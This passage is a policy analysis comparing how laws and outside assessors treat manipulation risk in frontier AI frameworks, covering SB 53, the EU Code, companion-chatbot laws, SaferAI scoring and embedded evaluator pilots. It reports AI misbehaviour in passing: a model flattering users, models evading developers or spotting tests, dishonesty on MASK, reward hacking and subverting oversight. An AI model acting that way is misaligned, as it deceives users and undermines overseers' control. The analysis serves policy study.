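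SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must cause it in one of the ways the law lists.

| Risk | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Listed, for expert-level help |
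| Cyber attacks | Compulsory | Listed, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Listed, if the model evades its developer or user |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting alone | Not a separate category | Listed |
| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Not listed |
| Harm to public mental health | An example to consider | Not listed |

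The law's thresholds are much lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which start at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. But the single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up slowly. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides in a year, each in a different home, the law would probably treat them as 1,000 incidents with one death each.

Some manipulation could still fall under SB 53 as theft, which includes theft by false pretenses. If a model ran a fake investment scheme on its own and took $5,000 from each of 250,000 people, the loss would be $1.25 billion, and a court might well treat the scheme as one incident. The theft category wouldn't apply if a criminal supervised the model, even if the loss were the same. None of the law's categories covers a stolen election.

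California also has less power to judge whether a framework is good enough. It can't order a large developer to add manipulation to its framework, because the law doesn't require frameworks to cover it. It can fine the developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a compliant framework, breaking its own framework, making false statements or not reporting an incident. The maximum EU fine for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would be $1.2 billion.

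Violations may also be hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. That could work if someone leaked a memo about a skipped weapons test, but it's less likely to work for manipulation, where an employee may not know whether a disappointing test result broke any promise.

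New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than California's SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report incidents. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar, so the RAISE Act is unlikely to expand coverage of manipulation much.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with rules abroad, found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Laws based on what companies already do tend to have the same gaps. Most companies' frameworks didn't cover manipulation in 2025, and neither did the law California passed that September.

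Federal policy could change what companies must cover, but it hasn't yet. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have made voluntary commitments under a White House accord signed in September 2026. Such commitments could improve how companies test the risks they already list without adding new risks to the list.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI both name harmful manipulation in their compliance frameworks but leave it out of the main categories of their voluntary policies. The timing suggests that they name it because of EU law. Anthropic didn't mention manipulation when it announced its compliance framework, just before SB 53 took effect. The framework included it by July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

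The companies have reasonable arguments for keeping the documents separate. Anthropic wants to use its own definition of catastrophe and keep its voluntary policy short, rather than expand it to "address every obligation we face". OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and, unlike the legal definitions, doesn't depend on how much computing power a model took to train.

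Legal risk may be another, less flattering reason. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so every extra promise in that document adds some risk. A company can reduce that risk by keeping its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and its minimum promises in the compliance framework. Neither company gives this as a reason, but their lawyers have probably considered it.

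The GovAI paper *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says that two separate documents weren't necessary, and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep one framework. Google's example at least shows that a company can put manipulation in its main policy and still operate in both California and the EU.

A separate compliance document also makes it easier to shorten the voluntary one. In February 2026, two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, without explanation. They suggest Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The compliance framework still covers all of them, so Anthropic hasn't stopped assessing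 them, but readers now need both documents to know what it tests for.

The public evidence suggests that OpenAI's coverage of manipulation is mostly a formality so far. The Code requires at least one measurable tier for manipulation, but OpenAI's document has none. The Code also requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, which OpenAI provides only for the other three risks. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better approach than the state-of-the-art model tests the Code requires.

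The AI Office gets OpenAI's full, unredacted framework, which may contain tiers that are missing from the public summary. That seems unlikely, though, because the summary says that OpenAI is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

OpenAI's other defense is that the field is too new, and it's true that nobody has established where severe harm from manipulation begins. But one of the Code's opening principles is that precaution matters most for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully. A rough tier that OpenAI expects to revise would fit that principle much better than no tier.

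Google is in a stronger position because it has a threshold, has run experiments with volunteers and has published a conclusion about at least one model. The AI Office could still object that a threshold with no published figure isn't "measurable". Anthropic is harder to judge because its public description omits the wording of its manipulation tiers.

Even a thin compliance document has some value. In April 2025, OpenAI could remove persuasion from its framework with a short explanation, and nobody outside the company had the power to object. A signatory that removed manipulation now would go against the Code and have to defend the change to the AI Office, which can see the full document. The AI Office can also ask why a tier is missing, and whether OpenAI's coverage becomes more than paperwork depends largely on whether the office asks.

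### Laws that address psychological harm directly

The AI Act also bans certain manipulative systems, whatever the developer's framework covers. One ban applies to AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

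Both bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose fines since August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble mentions harm to psychological health and harm that accumulates over time, so the bans aren't limited to single incidents as California's law is.

The Act's bans would still be hard to apply to a case like OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users. The update distorted some users' judgment, and the Act doesn't require the company to have intended that effect. But the first ban requires a "purposefully" manipulative technique, and OpenAI appears to have produced the flattery by accident. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't use that word, and a serious mental illness could count as a disability under it, though loneliness alone probably wouldn't.

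California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant like ChatGPT may qualify, since OpenAI's own figures suggest that some users become emotionally attached to it. The law requires operators to do several things:

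- They must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human.
- They must have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services.
- They must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.
- From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

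Unlike SB 53, the law lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a family doesn't have to wait for the attorney general to act.

The law addresses crises better than dependence. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes every night might never see a reminder. The annual count of referrals will also be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in trouble or that the chatbot has become better at detecting trouble. The law doesn't set a minimum score that a model must reach before release. New York has had a similar but shorter law since November 2025, which requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a person.

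In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft would prohibit emotional manipulation and bar companies from designing a service to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. Companies would have to look for signs of dependence and extreme emotion, remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over when a user talks explicitly about suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. The regulator took comments until late January 2026, and the final rules may differ from the draft.

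Some of these duties would be intrusive, because a company can't detect dependence without analyzing people's most private conversations. Users in China have good reason to worry about who else might read them. A rule against replacing social relationships is also vague enough to threaten services that help isolated people.

Unlike the American chatbot laws, the Chinese draft would require a company to carry out a safety assessment when it launches such a service, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Frontier frameworks usually require more safeguards when a model becomes more capable. Requiring a review when a service becomes more popular suits a harm that even a weak model can cause if enough people talk to it.

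## How outside assessors judge whether coverage is adequate

The EU's AI Office can read a company's unredacted framework. Everyone else judges coverage mostly from what the company publishes, and three groups do this systematically. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scores frameworks against a checklist. The Future of Life Institute has experts grade the companies, and METR compares the frameworks without scoring them.

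These methods can give odd results on manipulation. SaferAI scored OpenAI higher than Google for handling known risks, even though OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and Google has a threshold for manipulation.

### Scoring against a checklist

For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score ranges from 0% (the company doesn't mention the subject) to 100%. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

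Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score only 54%. SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that no AI company meets yet, so the differences between companies are more informative than the low scores.

Risk identification makes up a quarter of the total score. Of that quarter, 40% is for handling known risks, 20% for looking for unknown ones, and 40% for risk modeling (working out the steps by which a model could cause harm). The marks for known risks are split equally between covering the main ones and justifying any omissions.

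| Company | Covers the main risks | Justifies what it leaves out | Known risks, average | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 63% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 43% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 18% | 16% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 10% | 8% |

In the third column, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for explaining why they excluded certain risks. Amazon gave no reason for leaving out persuasion. Cohere said it left out nuclear and self-replication risks because studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". SaferAI still gave Cohere only 10%, partly because it didn't say what would lead it to reconsider.

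Companies scored even lower on searching for unknown risks, with nine at 0% and the other three at 10% or less. A harm that a company hasn't already thought of is therefore unlikely to get onto its list through its published processes.

SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it scored G42 too generously.

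### Scoring Google and OpenAI on manipulation

SaferAI graded OpenAI's current framework but the previous version of Google's. The rubric is public, so anyone can apply it to the current documents. The scores below are this report's interpretation of the rubric's wording, except where they match SaferAI's.

The first criterion is whether a framework covers four main risks for chatbots: cyber attacks, weapons, manipulation, and loss of control (including automated AI research). A company that omits one can still qualify if it scores above 50% for justifying its omissions. Companies get extra credit for splitting loss of control into more specific risks and for citing the research behind their lists.

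Google covers all four, so 75% seems to be the minimum. A generous grader might give 90% because version 3.1 of its framework describes starting from risk taxonomies and outside research, but a strict grader would stay at 75% because the taxonomies are internal.

OpenAI leaves out manipulation and scores exactly 50% for justification, so on a literal reading of the criteria it doesn't qualify for 75% by either route. SaferAI gave it 75% anyway, apparently because OpenAI divides autonomy risks so carefully, though a strict grader might give it 50%.

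A company can meet the second criterion, which concerns exclusions, by covering all four risks and breaking down loss of control, or by giving strong reasons for whatever it omits. Google seems to do the first, which could justify a score of 90%, but SaferAI gave it 10% because Google hadn't explained why it left out some kinds of loss of control, such as models copying themselves.

SaferAI gave OpenAI 50% here. It liked OpenAI's explanation for moving nuclear risks to a lower tier, but wanted to know which of the five criteria persuasion fails. A grader who looked only at manipulation would have one sentence of explanation to assess, and might give 10%.

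| Criterion | Google, strict | Google, generous | OpenAI, strict | OpenAI, generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main risks | 75% | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| Justifies what it leaves out | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Average | 43% | 90% | 30% | 63% |
| Has a written threshold for manipulation | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The ranges for the companies' average scores overlap, so two careful graders could rank the companies in opposite orders. SaferAI's published scores combine the strict column for Google with the generous one for OpenAI. This may be partly due to a mistake. In explaining Google's coverage score, SaferAI lists harmful manipulation among the risks covered, then says that "persuasion is excluded". Google added manipulation while SaferAI was doing its analysis, so the note about persuasion is probably left over from the previous version.

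The last row shows a clear difference between the companies, but SaferAI gives each company a single score for its written thresholds across all the risks that company has listed. OpenAI got 50% and Google 25%. OpenAI's lack of a manipulation threshold doesn't lower its score, because manipulation isn't on its list. A company with a vague threshold for manipulation could raise its score by removing manipulation from its list.

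Each of the two criteria for known risks is worth 5% of the overall score, so if Google dropped manipulation and its coverage score fell from 75% to 50%, its total would fall by only 1.25 percentage points.

Graders could also disagree about which document to read. OpenAI names manipulation in its compliance framework, so a grader who used that document would count the risk as covered, though still without a threshold. SaferAI faced the same choice with Anthropic and graded only the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it considered more comprehensive than the compliance framework. That was sensible for most of the 65 criteria, but the compliance framework is the relevant document for manipulation.

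### Expert grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks. By SaferAI's count, the Index has 33 indicators across six domains, including safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models. A panel of outside experts reads the evidence and gives each company letter grades.

A ranking can reverse when assessors consider the wider evidence. SaferAI put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google (20%) because Meta's framework contains firmer promises, while Google's relies on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". The index rates Google higher than Meta, as does AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, which gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a company can write a weak framework and still do good safety work.

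The institute also sends companies a questionnaire. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) includes a question on whether outsiders tested a company's model before release, who the testers were and which risks they covered. OpenAI answered that it had worked with the US and UK government institutes and three private labs, including METR, and had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model. The answers can reveal tests that a framework doesn't mention. But companies write the answers themselves, and a grader can't easily tell whether a test for "persuasion" involved 6,000 volunteers or a few hours of prompting.

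A grade for the whole company averages manipulation with whistleblowing rules, information security and everything else, so a reader can't tell from the grade whether the company tests for manipulation at all.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison with the EU Code of Practice is more useful for that. It sets the Code's requirements next to the frameworks of eight companies, row by row and without scores. The institute found no public framework for three of them, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The first row shows that the Code always includes manipulation and that only Google, of the other five companies, listed it as a category.

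That row also includes Anthropic's reason for leaving persuasion out in May 2025. After consulting experts, the company concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments". That position was fair then, but it is weaker now that researchers have measured manipulation and persuasion in large controlled experiments.

Assessors can read the same documents and reach different verdicts. Google promises to "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains" that could become severe. The Future of Life Institute counts this as part of Google's answer on unknown risks, while SaferAI gives Google 0% because the company describes no procedure for it. The institute likewise credits OpenAI for adversarial testing and rewards for people who report flaws. SaferAI gives that 0% too, because finding flaws in known systems is different from discovering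 a new kind of harm. SaferAI's reading seems better, since a promise to keep looking achieves little if nobody has the job of doing it.

### Side-by-side comparison

METR uses the simplest method. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* selects nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, and quotes what each company wrote about them, along with the matching passages from the EU Code and California's SB 53. A separate table lists every risk that each of the twelve frameworks covers.

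Quoting a framework's wording lets readers judge it for themselves. This is the quickest method if you only want to know whether a company mentions manipulation. It also avoids arguments over scores and the false precision of deciding whether a paragraph deserves 25% or 50%.

The drawback is that the table doesn't show how much work is behind a mention. It lists manipulation for both Google and NVIDIA, although NVIDIA has no threshold for it, and it doesn't show whether either company has run a test.

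METR's persuasion heading also covers only malicious users, so METR might not mention a company that tested whether its model manipulates people without being asked to.

### Documents and practice

SaferAI grades companies on what they promise, which is the biggest weakness of its method and one it acknowledges. A company might do more or less than it writes down. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on the model's abilities and risks). Without independent audits, outsiders usually can't tell which companies keep their promises.

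A clear commitment can still be inadequate. xAI has one of the few numerical thresholds that bear on deception. Future of Life Institute reports that xAI's models must show a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model's statements contradict its beliefs. Anyone can verify whether a model meets that threshold, which isn't true of Google's wording on manipulation. But a model with a 49% dishonesty rate would pass. SaferAI acknowledges that it checks whether a threshold exists and can't judge whether the company set it at the right level.

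Some of the evidence assessors need is also getting harder to trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. An assessor who counts a published test as proof of coverage would miss that problem. The report also notes that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary.

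### Whose idea of a severe risk?

All three methods start from roughly the same risks that the companies themselves consider important. SaferAI's four main risks are nearly the same as the EU Code's four compulsory ones, and psychological harm isn't among them. A company could score 100% for coverage while ignoring how its chatbot affects users with delusions, and it wouldn't have to justify the omission.

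Cohere's low score doesn't reflect some of the harms its framework covers. According to METR's table, the framework includes child sexual exploitation and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. NVIDIA's covers large-scale discrimination as well as manipulation. Most of the other frameworks don't name these serious harms, but they earn no credit under SaferAI's main test of coverage because they aren't among its four risks. Even with credit for them, Cohere would have scored badly because it leaves out several of the standard risks, but a reader who saw only the 10% might assume that its list was nearly empty.

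The *International AI Safety Report* provides a broader yardstick. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers. It has chapters on eight kinds of risk:

| Risk in the report | Place in most companies' frameworks |
|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Common |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Common |
| Loss of control | Common, in varying forms |
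| Influence and manipulation | Rare |
| Criminal use of AI-generated content | Mostly outside |
| Unreliable systems | Mostly outside |
| Effects on jobs | Outside |
| Risks to human autonomy | Mostly outside |

The second column is a rough reading of METR's table. Most frameworks cover two to four risk domains, so they leave out about half of the risks these experts considered worth a chapter. Leaving out a risk can be reasonable. No company could set a sensible release threshold for unemployment, for example, because the effect depends on the whole economy. Leaving out human autonomy is harder to justify, because a user's growing dependence on a chatbot comes from how one company's product behaves.

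### Do longer lists make things worse?

If assessors reward coverage, companies have a reason to add categories, which could leave too few resources for each one, as Anthropic fears. Suppose a company has 60 people who test for dangerous abilities and divides them evenly among categories. Going from four categories to twelve would cut the team for each from 15 people to five. Five people may be too few to build a good biology test, so adding categories could make the company less likely to catch the deadliest problem.

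The assessors accept a version of this argument in their own work. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, dropping subjects the 2025 edition had covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright. They reasoned that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies could cover the rest. SaferAI stopped grading system cards and research papers so that it could grade frameworks more thoroughly.

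But those were choices about what to study, and both groups explained them. The companies mostly don't explain their short lists. Under SaferAI's rubric, a company can get credit for leaving out a risk if it supports the decision with research, published threat modeling or named experts, so a long list isn't required. OpenAI could have argued in two pages that no model is close to dangerous persuasion, cited its own test results, and said what finding would change its conclusion. It would probably have scored better for that than for adding the word "manipulation" to a table.

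The dilution argument is also much weaker against adding just manipulation or psychological harm, since companies already do some of that work.

Assessors could reduce the incentive to pad a list of risks by giving a category full credit only if the company has set a threshold for it, published a test result and said what happens if a model fails. Google would get most of the credit for manipulation, but not all, because its threshold is so vague. NVIDIA would get little, because it only names the category. A company that met all three conditions in four categories would score higher than one that only named twelve.

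### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside assessors can judge more than a company's documents if the company lets them see its work, and some companies began to allow this in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Sam Altman had pledged in September that OpenAI would do the same, and on November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

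The OpenAI program is narrower than the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive than employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the program and praised the choice of partners, but argued that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

Even with full access, outside evaluators might not examine manipulation, because each has its own subject. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Alignment means, roughly, whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. A model that manipulates users without instructions could count as misaligned, so an alignment assessment could cover manipulation.

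Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. They will look at whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning. All four questions concern threats to OpenAI's oversight of its models rather than psychological harm to users.

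Of the outside assessors, Transluce comes closest to judging whether coverage of manipulation is adequate. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, including how well they capture "deception, manipulation, and reward hacking". (Reward hacking is when a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.) It's unclear whether "manipulation" here refers to manipulating users or the people and systems that supervise the model. If it means users, this could be the first time outsiders have checked OpenAI's internal tests for that behavior.

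Neither Apollo nor Transluce names psychological harm as an aim of its pilot. Transluce has tested how models respond to users in crisis, so it would be well placed to study this harm, but six weeks is short even for the work already planned.

Anthropic's situation is harder to judge. METR is best known for measuring what AI agents can do on their own, so its staff will probably concentrate on that. Employee-like access might still let them see how Anthropic applies the manipulation tiers in its compliance framework, which the public can't read, but only if they decided this was worth their time.

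Earlier outside testing had the same gap. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists the main areas that outsiders examined for GPT-5: long-running autonomy, scheming and deception, planning of lab work, and hacking. OpenAI presents such tests as a supplement to the ones it runs under the Preparedness Framework, so it's not surprising that they mostly follow the framework's list of risks. A risk removed from that list can lose both internal and external testing.

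Apollo Research's design for embedded evaluations could reinforce this. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers only loss of control, and under its design, evaluators verify or falsify the safety claims a developer makes. That's a good way to stop a company from overstating its case. But if other evaluators adopt the same design and a company claims nothing about manipulation, they'll have no manipulation claims to check. Someone would first have to get the company to make a claim, such as that its new model manipulates users no more often than the old one.

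Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If the other evaluators have the same right and use it, readers should at least learn which harms no evaluator was asked to examine.
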